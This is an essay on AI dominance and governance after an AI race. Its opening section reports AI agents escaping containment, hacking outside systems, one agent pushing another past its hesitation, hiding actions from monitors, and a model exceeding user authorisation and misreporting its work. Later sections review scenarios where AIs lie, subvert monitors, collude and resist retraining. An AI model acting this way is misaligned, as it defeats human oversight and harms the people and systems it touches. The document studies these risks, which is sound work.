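In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into real computer systems during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

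OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, although their behaviour did not improve their scores. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. They also adopted goals from other agents. One agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

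OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed some unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety.

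On 20 September, another OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot, although the model was supposed to be working offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and the use of tools by its most capable models.

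OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Before resuming, it used teams of AI agents to attack its defences. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents could still escape and that it then repaired the weaknesses. OpenAI found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

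Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

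By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), the company said some models had used the internet in unintended ways or lacked the ideal restrictions, so the figure is not a count of escapes. OpenAI considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe it had found, but its review was still under way.

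OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within limits. Jain found it hard to balance persistence against obedience. A dominant state would face the same difficulty, because an AI inspector persistent enough to find covert programmes may also break into places it has no authority to search.

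Other companies have had milder trouble. NewCore, a security company, counted 31 failed attempts in five days by two of xAI's agents to open apps on its employees' accounts, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. One owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own. NewCore has a commercial interest in publicising such behaviour.

### From these agents to an AI police force

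The July incident is limited evidence about future systems. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack software and had reduced their safeguards, so they were not behaving as a product would in ordinary use. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to rule anyone. The company also caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before release. The faster response in September is encouraging, but that escape was much smaller, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI would stop a large group of agents in time.

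The incidents are stronger evidence against the idea that more capable AI will automatically be more obedient. In July the agents also had a narrow goal, yet they pursued it in ways nobody had approved. The agents had written out their reasoning, so investigators could partly reconstruct why. They might learn much less from a system that hid its reasoning.

AI company leaders expect the danger to grow. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Amodei warned in September that a more capable group of such agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the incidents early warnings but said current systems could not yet do damage on the scale he fears.

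Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that some American banks have responded by limiting how long their AI agents can work, keeping passwords out of the agents' reach and preparing to carry on if they have to switch an agent off. A dominant state could copy some of this, but its AI would need wide access to do its job, and the state would have no substitute for it if it had already dismissed its human inspectors and soldiers. An 11-day shutdown would do little to help a covert programme that needs several years, but it could be disastrous if a rival was waiting for a chance to attack.

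### Stopping after victory

A state that has won the AI race no longer has a rival to stay ahead of. One proposal is that it should therefore stop at AI just strong enough to keep the peace, and wait a long time before building anything more capable. This pause is a fallback, and the proposal's first choice is for governments to stop sooner, before any state or coalition becomes militarily supreme.

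He thinks a peacekeeping AI would need less alignment than a superintelligence because its job is narrower. It would have to prevent wars, stop anyone from building smarter AI or other terrible weapons, and leave other decisions to people. If we could copy human minds, he would trust a billion copies of certain people to do this. Systems about as intelligent and well-meaning as today's typical AI researcher might also manage it, with checks to stop them from exceeding their authority.

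He would not trust the same systems to build a superintelligence. They would have to create successors that were both well-meaning and wise enough to create good successors of their own, and so on up to the limits of intelligence. One early mistake could pass into every later generation. Along the way, the AI might come to understand the world in terms that no human could follow. It might also become so persuasive that people could no longer get impartial advice from it.

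A state might improve its chance of keeping control if it stopped building new generations of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 2% chance of escaping control. The chance that none has escaped is 90% after five generations but 36% after 50. If the state stopped at the fifth generation and those systems then had a 0.1% chance of escaping each year, the chance of keeping control for the next century would be about 82%.

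Peacekeeping would still require a great deal of trust. The author accepts that an AI able to monitor every country would need to be reliably aligned. If several powers ran it jointly, it would also need enough force to stop any of them from disabling it, so humans could no longer defeat it. An AI with a narrow task can therefore have almost unlimited power. It would also have to make judgements, such as whether a new computing method is dangerous enough to justify an attack.

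### Would a long pause help?

One commenter argues that a pause of five years or more could establish that peacekeeping AI follows instructions and isn't plotting against anyone. But he doubts that waiting longer would solve the problem of how to control something incomprehensibly more intelligent than people. The author replies that five to ten years is only about two election cycles, which is too short for most people to understand and consent to what comes next. He would let at least one new generation grow up first and leave the remaining problems to them.

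Another commenter thinks that humans will already have lost control of the decision about superintelligence. On this view, if people have handed their security to AI, either it is trustworthy enough to make that decision or humanity is already doomed. This overlooks the possibility that matters most to the proposal, an AI that can be trusted to guard a border but not to design its own successors. It is still an open question whether such an AI could be capable enough to police the world.

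*AI pause will likely backfire* makes an older objection, that alignment research achieved little before researchers had capable systems to study. This is a stronger argument against pausing early than against pausing after victory, when researchers would have very capable systems to study. In a separate discussion, Davidson worries that an early pause could use up limited political support too soon. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from a pause shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another participant answers that an early pause could build the institutions for a later one. Davidson accepts this, but says a pause with no visible benefit could also make the next one less likely.

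A pause might also never end. One critic expects permanent stagnation if the winner cares more about keeping power than about improving the world. This critic would rather trust a thoughtful AI than today's leaders. The proposal's author suggests fixing dates in advance, such as resuming AI development after 100 years and sending out the first ship to colonise space after 200, unless 80% of people vote against it. He considers stagnation a smaller danger than rushing. But a government that benefited from the pause could cancel the dates, unless it had given its AI the power to enforce them.

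The winner could also have reason to race again during the pause, because better algorithms would gradually let a covert programme catch up with the frozen AI. The state would still have far more copies of its AI, but it might not know how far the programme had got, so a convincing rumour could lead it to start building stronger AI again.

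## What do scenario writers say happens after one state wins?

Strategists seldom describe the years after a state wins the AI race, but scenario writers usually do, if only briefly, because a story needs an ending. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, drawing on trends, wargames and expert feedback. In its "slowdown" ending, the United States controls a world government by about 2030. In its "race" ending, AI has killed humanity by then.

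### How the United States pulls ahead

The story's leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in 2026, when China has only 12% of the world's AI compute. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain begins to suspect that its best system, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and the company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. If two of the six had voted the other way, the story would have continued to the race ending.

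When OpenBrain slows down, DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain's researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. Agent-4 made AI research 70 times as fast, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast, so it needs three and a half months to do what Agent-4 did in one.

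The president restores the American lead by consolidating the country's AI industry. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies, to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by 25% and later by 40%, at which point a year's work takes 20 months. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses, but neither side trusts the other enough to sign an agreement.

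In *AI 2027*, the American AI speeds up research 200-fold by February 2028 and the Chinese AI 150-fold. At those speeds, the American lead grows each month by about four years of research at the human pace. But *AI 2027* also notes that any line of research eventually reaches its limits. If human researchers would need five years to reach them, the American AI gets there in nine days and the Chinese AI in twelve. The lead lasts only if the leader keeps starting new lines of research, or turns its results into factories and weapons before the follower does.

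The president asks the AI for advice, and it describes three options: hold back and let China overtake the United States, race until the United States can crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race, and both countries build robot factories and new weapons. In April 2028, OpenBrain creates a superintelligence called Safer-4.

### A treaty with secret terms

In the scenario, China could not take the time to make its AI safe without falling further behind, and its new model, DeepCent-2, secretly does not care about China. The Americans tell Beijing they suspect this and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights, but Beijing fears a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests for the Chinese to run themselves. Older Chinese models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes.

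In one scenario, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 secretly offers the American AI Safer-4 a deal in July 2028. Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. In exchange for a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The two AIs also draft a generous peace treaty to show the public. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House.

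The AIs design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements. It keeps to the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and the two countries replace their old chips in step so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Inspectors don't need to find every old chip, because once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wants to attack the other must first defeat the AI in its own forces.

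This would protect strongly against a surprise attack but less well against a covert programme, which could use the chips that nobody replaced to develop its own AI over many years. The story doesn't mention those chips again.

In this scenario, pro-democracy protests spread across China around 2030, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, then overthrows China's rulers, whom the treaty has protected for about two years, and elections follow. The American and Chinese AIs have been planning the coup for years. Similar events take place elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control.

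The American victory in *AI 2027* depends on China losing control of its AI. If DeepCent-2, China's AI, had been loyal, the same negotiation might have produced a lasting division of power, with a larger share for the United States but no way to bring down the Chinese government from within. So the ending gives little support to the idea that a lead in compute is enough to win. China also agrees to the settlement only because it doesn't know the terms. A government aware of this scenario would be more suspicious of any treaty that required it to replace its chips with a joint design.

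### Which Americans are in control?

After the consolidation, the committee that oversees OpenBrain has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, so at most 20 people control the technology that will determine the future of about eight billion. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules, and all members can read the records of how the others use it. Some members have thought about seizing power but hold back because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them, and because the AI's reasoning is readable, which would make it hard to hide that the AI was loyal to them.

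The committee also has to decide how far the AI may influence the 2028 election. It gives both main parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly because a member might expose unequal access. The vice president trails badly in March but leads by five points in September, after the treaty, and wins easily. When voters ask him who controls the AI, he refers vaguely to a group of experts.

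The election is less fair than the candidates' equal access to AI suggests. In May the government releases a smaller superhuman AI to the public with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. That helps the candidate whose main weakness is public anger about AI, even if the AI also writes speeches for his opponent.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, almost all government revenue is on course by 2029 to come from AI companies. Most people live well on a basic income, and foreign aid has ended poverty in developing countries. The state runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly confines itself to real crime. Even the richest tycoons rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs." In 2030 the United States controls a world government, but the scenario doesn't name the Americans who exercise that control. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues think this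 future would turn out well for most people, but they expect much more dramatic changes by about 2035, so they don't present this way of life as permanent.

### The ending in which nobody wins

In the race ending, Agent-4 stays in use and its successor, Agent-5, serves Agent-4's goals. By mid-2028 officials almost always follow Agent-5's advice, and the AIs meant to monitor it no longer do. Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs tell Chinese generals the same about the United States. Both countries put AI in charge of much of their armed forces.

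In 2029 the two governments sign a treaty much like the one in the slowdown ending, with its own Consensus-1. In this ending, though, neither parent AI is loyal to anyone, and the treaty is a bargain between them at humanity's expense. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, when its position is completely secure, and then releases biological weapons in major cities. Drones hunt down the survivors.

Until then, ordinary people would struggle to tell which ending they were living in. In both, the arms race stops, and AI cures diseases, makes people rich, and manages the loss of jobs so well that they don't mind. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has nothing to gain by striking early, so people grow more confident with every week that passes without treachery. An American government that had defeated its rivals would have the same difficulty, because years of prosperity and obedience from its AI would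 not prove that it was still in charge.

The happier ending of *AI 2027* also depends on Agent-4 accepting defeat. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a forum scenario based on it, changes this assumption because such a capable and misaligned system might not "go down without a fight." The rest of the story is very different, even though the new version makes alignment slightly easier.

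### The plans in *AI 2040*

Kokotajlo's team returned to the subject in July 2026 with *AI 2040*. In its scenarios, a president faces a choice in the late 2020s. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* lists the options as racing, sabotage, slowdown, shutdown or a more complex deal. The team recommends the deal, which it calls Plan A, and describes it at length. It covers the other plans in short scenarios.

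Plan B, sabotage, comes closest to a deliberate attempt at dominance. The president forms a coalition without China or Russia and declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first. He merges American AI development into a single project under his control. The coalition uses cyberattacks, sabotage and eventually force against Chinese data centres and chip factories. This delays China only modestly, and by 2031 analysts expect it to reach superintelligence before the end of the year. The president can either go to war or ease the limits on American AI and let it take over. The team would tell him to refuse both and look for a better plan. It ranks even a well-executed Plan B below a deal or a shutdown.

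The scenario doesn't describe a settled order after either choice. If the United States won a war, it would still have to disarm a nuclear power of 1.4 billion people, many of whom would know how to build AI. One president would also command the only American AI project, with no competing company or foreign rival to restrain him. If he let AI take over instead, the United States might defeat China without any American deciding what happened next.

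Under Plan C, the leading American project gives up some of its lead to make its AI safer, without a deal with China. OpenBrain does this when it replaces Agent-4, so the slowdown ending is a detailed example of the plan. The ending also shows the plan's main weakness, which is that a project can't use the same lead both to make its AI safer and to hold China back. OpenBrain recovers only because the president gives it other companies' chips, and he can do that only once.

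Plan C also ends in a transfer of power to AI. AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap describes how people might prepare for this with much less time than under Plan A. The AI would need good philosophical judgement, since it might have to decide what counts as torture or slavery for kinds of minds that don't yet exist. In a discussion of the roadmap, a team member admits that such judgement may be very hard to create and wishes they had thought about it more carefully.

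Plan S would shut down frontier development for decades. Plan D is a race with no deal and few restraints, and the race produces superintelligence by early 2031. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, says the world is already on track for a "really scary status quo."

The short scenarios are vague about what happens after one state wins, partly by choice. In a discussion on GreaterWrong, Kokotajlo says that he gave Plans S, B and the others less detail and let them trail off without a definite outcome. As a result, the scenario closest to American dominance ends before it describes how anyone would govern.

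A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's plan objected that its scenarios ignore an obvious possibility, a simple government takeover of the AI companies. The reader thinks such a takeover would be legal and popular, and doubts that a government afraid enough of superintelligence to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands. Plan B partly covers this possibility, since the president takes control in it, but he does so to fight China. A president who took over the companies because voters disliked them would have the same power at home without having chosen to seek dominance abroad.

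### The authors' odds

The team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The remaining 80–95% covers sabotage, slowdown, shutdown, racing and anything the team hasn't thought of. Even if the world follows Plan A, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, so the chance of following Plan A and avoiding catastrophe is about 4–17%. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of Plan A's chances when he discussed the scenario with Lawfare.

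The chance of a successful American order may be small. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. Even considering everything, including the chance that governments act wisely, he doesn't expect anyone to work out how to control AI in time. If he is right, a state that wins the race will probably not control its AI.

Plan A tries to avoid a winner by letting other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Growth could still create a dominant state by accident. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years the United States would have pulled ahead ninefold and could easily crush its rival. The plan therefore limits how fast countries may grow and confines AI-driven growth to zones that everyone can monitor. If the deal collapsed, governments would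 destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could use the additional compute to race.

Even the deal's supporters don't expect it to last long by itself. In the same essay, Scott Alexander cites New START and the Iran nuclear agreement as warnings, and thinks a deal used only to delay would probably collapse within fifty years. A dominant state would depend less on its rivals' agreement, but it would need its later governments to keep enforcing the order.

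### When companies hold the power

A country can also win the race without its government gaining the most from it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures that differ in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it. In one, "Big AI", the United States controls the supply of advanced chips and China can't keep up. A few American companies own the best models, the cloud computing that runs them and the apps people use to access them. Pressure from investors and fear of misuse lead these companies to stop releasing advanced models openly, so smaller competitors lose their main way of catching up.

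The Big AI scenario has two possible endings. In "The Agent Economy", AI workers drive growth while human labour and ethics fall behind. In "Silicon Blackmail", the companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them, so the US government has lost as well as China. This wouldn't count as dominance by a state unless the government regained control of its companies. In the scenario, AI still needs human oversight, so the companies would depend on their employees in a way that OpenBrain's committee soon would not.

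RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) likewise treats centralisation as a main influence on who gains power. Some of its eight scenarios favour the United States and others favour its adversaries, which makes it a useful corrective to stories in which centralisation and American victory go together. In *A History of the Future* (2025), by the blogger L Rudolf L, no state gains control of the world by 2040. AI and robots still gradually make people less important to the economy, a problem that one state's victory would not necessarily solve.

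### The endings compared

The table adds Plan A for contrast. "Left open" means that the scenario stops before the matter is settled.

| Scenario | Who rules | What restrains rivals | What others receive | Politics at home | What becomes of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending | A small American circle, through a world government | Treaty chips, and a Chinese AI that betrays Beijing | Basic income, aid and new governments | Elections continue, but a committee controls the AI | Still in place when the story ends |
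| Race ending | Misaligned AI | The American and Chinese AIs merge their interests | Luxury, then death | Leaders keep their offices but lose their power | AI replaces it and kills humanity |
| Plan B | The president, at first | Cyberattacks, sabotage and force | Left open | One AI project under the president | Ends in a choice between war and rule by AI |
| Plan C | The leading project, at first | A lead that safety work uses up | Left open | Left open | Transfer of power to AI |
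| Silicon Blackmail | A few American companies | American control of chips | Services bought from those companies | Government can't challenge the companies | Left open after 2029 |
| Plan A | No single state | Mutual inspection | Access to AI and a share of the wealth | Democracy, with a citizens' dividend | AI takes over some powers around 2040 |

None of these stories shows people running a stable American order for even a decade. The slowdown ending comes closest, but it covers 2030 in only three paragraphs and includes only one presidential election. It doesn't show whether a later president keeps his predecessor's promises, or whether the new Chinese government wants its own AI. A new democracy might resent American control as much as the Communist Party did.

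Nuclear weapons also fade from the story. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" in early 2028, when the United States is still building its robot army. Two years later, conflicts around the world die down or end in America's favour, but readers don't learn whether Russia has given up its weapons or the United States has found a defence against them. Whether the order lasts depends more on the answer than on how quickly the United States builds its robots.

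The scenarios avoid many political problems by making the AI extraordinarily good at politics. In one, an AI called Safer-4 can end a superpower's government without bloodshed and persuade workers to welcome unemployment. A superintelligence might be able to do both, but giving the winner such an AI leaves out most of what normally brings empires down, such as resentment, corruption and mistakes. It would also be hard to make a winner with such an AI keep its promises to its own citizens.

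In these scenarios, the winners seldom stop to think about what to do next. In the slowdown ending, people begin settling space within about two years of the treaty. *Pause at least after unipolarity*, which proposes a long halt after victory, predicts that the victor's military supremacy will be stronger and more stable than America's was in 2000, and could support a pause of perhaps centuries. If that is right, the winners in these endings are choosing to hurry, though they may feel unable to wait if their supremacy is less secure.

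### How much can a scenario show?

A good scenario can show that an outcome could be reached without any step that looks absurd. Someone who thinks the United States could never dominate China without a war can examine the route in *AI 2027* and say where it fails. The detail also reveals conditions that a general argument may leave out. In the story, the United States can use its lead to prevail only because its government seizes compute, the AI is successfully repaired, and there is a traitor inside China's data centres.

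The same detail makes a story unlikely to come true exactly as written. The slowdown ending needs at least six things to happen: the committee votes to slow down, Agent-4 accepts being shut down, researchers make its successors safe within months, China doesn't go to war, China's AI betrays its government, and the committee doesn't fall under one person's control. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six happening would be about 12%. American dominance might also come about in many other ways, so estimating its chance would mean adding up the chances of all the paths to it, including those nobody has written down.

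Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers read one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations studied earlier scenario projects, including one that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, when it designed its own. If several scenarios end with power in very few hands, their writers may have discovered the same tendency or borrowed the same assumption.

A scenario's early predictions can be checked, but they test only part of the story. Alexander says *AI 2027* foresaw the rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026, though he co-wrote it and so isn't a neutral judge. "The Plateau", a future described by Özcan and colleagues, fits 2026 less well. It predicted that progress would stall by the end of the year and that general-purpose agents would still lose track of long tasks. But OpenAI's agents spent part of that summer breaking into other organisations'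 systems.

An accurate forecast for 2026 is weak evidence that a scenario is right about politics in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their predictions up to 2026 largely on existing trends, and warn that their uncertainty rises sharply after that, once AI begins to speed up AI research. They thought the progress they predicted for 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research had moved to the end of 2028. There are no comparable trends for predicting whether a Chinese leader will trust an American warning, or whether 20 powerful people will keep sharing control of a superintelligence.

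Scenarios are more useful for testing a policy than for predicting its result. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, offers its scenarios for this purpose. A rule that lets every committee member read the others' conversations with the AI, for example, makes a plot by one member harder in the slowdown ending. In the race ending the rule is useless, because the AI itself is plotting and has already subverted its monitors. Under Plan B it would help only if the president agreed to share control with a committee while he was preparing for war, which would give him a strong excuse to refuse.

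## Would a dominant state hand power to wider institutions?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, other countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls. In a real handover, the dominant state would have to obey shared institutions even when it lost a vote.

Some people predict that a dominant state will not survive unless it hands power to wider institutions. Others argue that it ought to hand over power, which could be true even if it were able to rule alone for a thousand years. A handover would end the state's dominance, so it could only protect other things the state values, such as its safety, its wealth and the ban on dangerous AI.

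### What a selfish state might gain

Sharing control could make enforcement easier. A government that helped to write the rules, and can vote to change them, has more reason to report smugglers and search its own territory. If people accept the rules as legitimate, many will obey even when nobody is watching. The dominant state could gain some of this cooperation by offering a generous settlement while keeping control, but other countries would then have to trust its promises. A real handover would make those promises much harder to break.

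Suppose sole control is worth 100 a year to the state and has a 2% chance of ending each year, while a share in control is worth 60 a year and has a 0.5% chance of ending each year. If the state gets nothing once an arrangement ends, the arrangement's total value is its yearly value divided by the sum of its hazard rate (the yearly chance of ending) and the state's discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value of sole control | Value of shared control |
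|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1,429 | 1,091 |
| 3% | 2,000 | 1,714 |
| 1.75% | 2,667 | 2,667 |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 6,000 |

A state shares control only if it is patient enough, and a president who thinks mainly about his own term is probably impatient. If dominance is already very secure, even a patient state has little reason to share it. For example, with hazard rates of 0.1% for sole control and 0.05% for shared control, the state would share only if its discount rate were below 0.025%.

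Leaders may also fear what their successors would do with the AI. Suppose a party values control by its own president at 100, shared international control at 40, and control by its opponents at −50. It would prefer to share control if its chance of holding the presidency were below 60%. Two evenly matched parties would both prefer to share, but a dictator who expected to stay in office would not.

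Governments have bound their successors in this way before. In "The Origins of Human Rights Regimes" (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik studies the negotiations that created the European Convention on Human Rights. New democracies such as Italy favoured a binding court, partly to protect themselves against a return of dictatorship at home, while Britain and other long-established democracies resisted one. If he is right, a dominant state that trusts its own institutions will see less need for foreign checks on them.

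It might be wrong to trust the US government with sole control of superintelligent AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns that one corrupt official, a successful coup or a sophisticated hack could turn the United States into an autocracy "more absolute than any in history." If several governments shared control of the AI, a plotter in Washington could capture only part of it. But the president, who is best placed to seize power, would have to approve sharing control.

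### Reasons to keep control

More partners mean more places from which the technology can leak. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thinks a multilateral project might be unable to prevent leaks, and that this alone could be a reason to reject such a project. If each of nine member states had an independent 1% chance a year of having the AI stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 8.6%. Splitting the AI so that no member holds a working copy would reduce this risk but make the system harder to run.

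Shared control could also slow enforcement. If a covert programme is a few weeks from breakout, a council whose members disagree about the evidence may act too late. Some members may have covert programmes of their own to protect. The formerly dominant state might also fear revenge from countries it had sanctioned or bombed. For reasons like these, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* may be right to assume that a state with a decisive advantage would entrench it.

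A self-interested state is most likely to share power when it expects its lead to shrink, when enforcement takes a lot of its resources, or when its leaders expect to lose office. The first two conditions describe a state whose dominance is already weak. A state with a growing lead that needs few resources for enforcement could probably survive without sharing power, so it would need some other reason to share it.

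### The case that it ought to

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having set out to create one. The project's governing board would decide which goals and rules to give the AI. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could disarm other militaries, stop rival projects and claim the resources of space. It could still return power to others, but only if its board chose to.

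Forethought therefore wants several democratic governments to run the project, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it. It argues that this matters far more than including every country, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

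The multiplication is a reasonable way to compare the range of views a government might hear, but not to measure consent. The nine founding members that Forethought proposes elsewhere have about 760 million people, so more than 90% of humanity would have no government among the founders. Many of those people already live under governments they can't remove, and they would not gain a say if those governments got votes. Admitting more countries gradually, under clear conditions, would address both worries better than excluding them permanently.

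### Is a world state inevitable?

In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that countries will probably hand power to a single world state within 100 to 200 years. He defines a world state as an organisation that alone may use force legitimately, that people accept as rightful, and that can act as a unit. It would not need a single army or a central decision-making body, and today's countries could keep local powers.

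Two pressures drive Wendt's argument. Weapons keep getting more destructive, which makes war a worse way to settle disputes. People and states also want others to recognise them as equals, and they struggle until they get that recognition. Wendt expects this to carry the world through five stages:

1. a system of states that accept no limits on conflict;
2. a society of states that respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars;
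3. a world society that settles its disputes peacefully;
4. collective security, in which all states defend any member under threat;
5. a world state whose decisions bind everyone.

He thinks the world can't settle at any of the first four stages, because each leaves somebody without secure recognition. He accepts that a conqueror could reach the final stage more directly if it recognised the people it had defeated as full subjects.

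Vaughn Shannon, another political scientist, objected in 2005 that this leaves too little room for choice. Leaders can refuse to recognise others, and nothing guarantees that they will change their minds. States may also get the recognition they want without merging, as Canada does from the United States.

Wendt argues that unrecognised people drive history forward because they can make trouble for those who ignore them. Rome's Italian allies rebelled in 91 BCE after Rome refused them citizenship, and Rome then gave it to most of them. If dominance in AI let a state find and stop every rebel easily, that state would feel little of this pressure. It might also grant recognition without sharing power. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to nearly all the empire's free inhabitants, but by then citizens could not vote an emperor out of office.

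### Kant's despotism and Deudney's restraints

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government spreads over more territory. He thought a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. For lasting peace, he preferred a federation of free republics that kept their independence and gave up war among themselves.

Kant therefore predicted that the despotism would collapse, as well as objecting to it on moral grounds. AI weakens the prediction more than the moral objection. If machines could carry a government's orders to every village and check that people obeyed, its laws would no longer lose force with distance, and the despotism might not collapse.

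In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are unsafe both under anarchy, when nothing restrains their neighbours, and under despotism, when nothing restrains their ruler. He proposes that states bind one another through shared institutions that none of them can command alone, an arrangement he calls "negarchy". His main example is the United States between the Constitution of 1787 and the Civil War, when the states formed a union but kept their own governments and militias.

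In "Bounding Superpowers", an essay on public safety and republican constitutionalism, Deudney and Devanshu Singh (2024) write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In Deudney's terms, the danger is that nobody could restrain whoever held such powers, whether a government or the AI itself. A republican answer would divide control, so that nobody could direct a superintelligence without the agreement of others who had reasons to refuse.

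The early United States is an awkward model for a handover. In 1789 the federal army had fewer than 1,000 soldiers, so the states could resist the federal government if it exceeded its powers. A dominant AI state would begin with nearly all the force and would have to give up much of it before anyone could restrain it. Mutual restraint is much easier to build before one side has won. Even the American arrangement broke down in 1861, in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

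### Intelsat: control with a date for renegotiation

The United States once gave up control of an important technology. In the early 1960s it led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Instead it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents this as a precedent for sharing AGI.

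Each member's share of the satellites' costs also set its share of votes and profits. The negotiators based these shares on expected use, which they estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. They included calls between the American mainland and places such as Hawaii, which inflated the American share.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, never less than half | At most 40%, whatever its use |
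| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Who decides | A committee with weighted votes | A weighted board, plus an assembly with one vote per country |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Allowed after a set procedure |

Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1%, but it is 61% in the agreement's list of shares. The difference affects whether the United States would have kept a majority if new members had taken the maximum 17% of the total, shrinking the founders' shares in proportion. A 61% share would have fallen to 50.6%, and a 60.1% share to just below half. COMSAT's ownership share later fell to about a quarter, as other countries used the system more.

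Even under the interim terms, the United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to its own, and since Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

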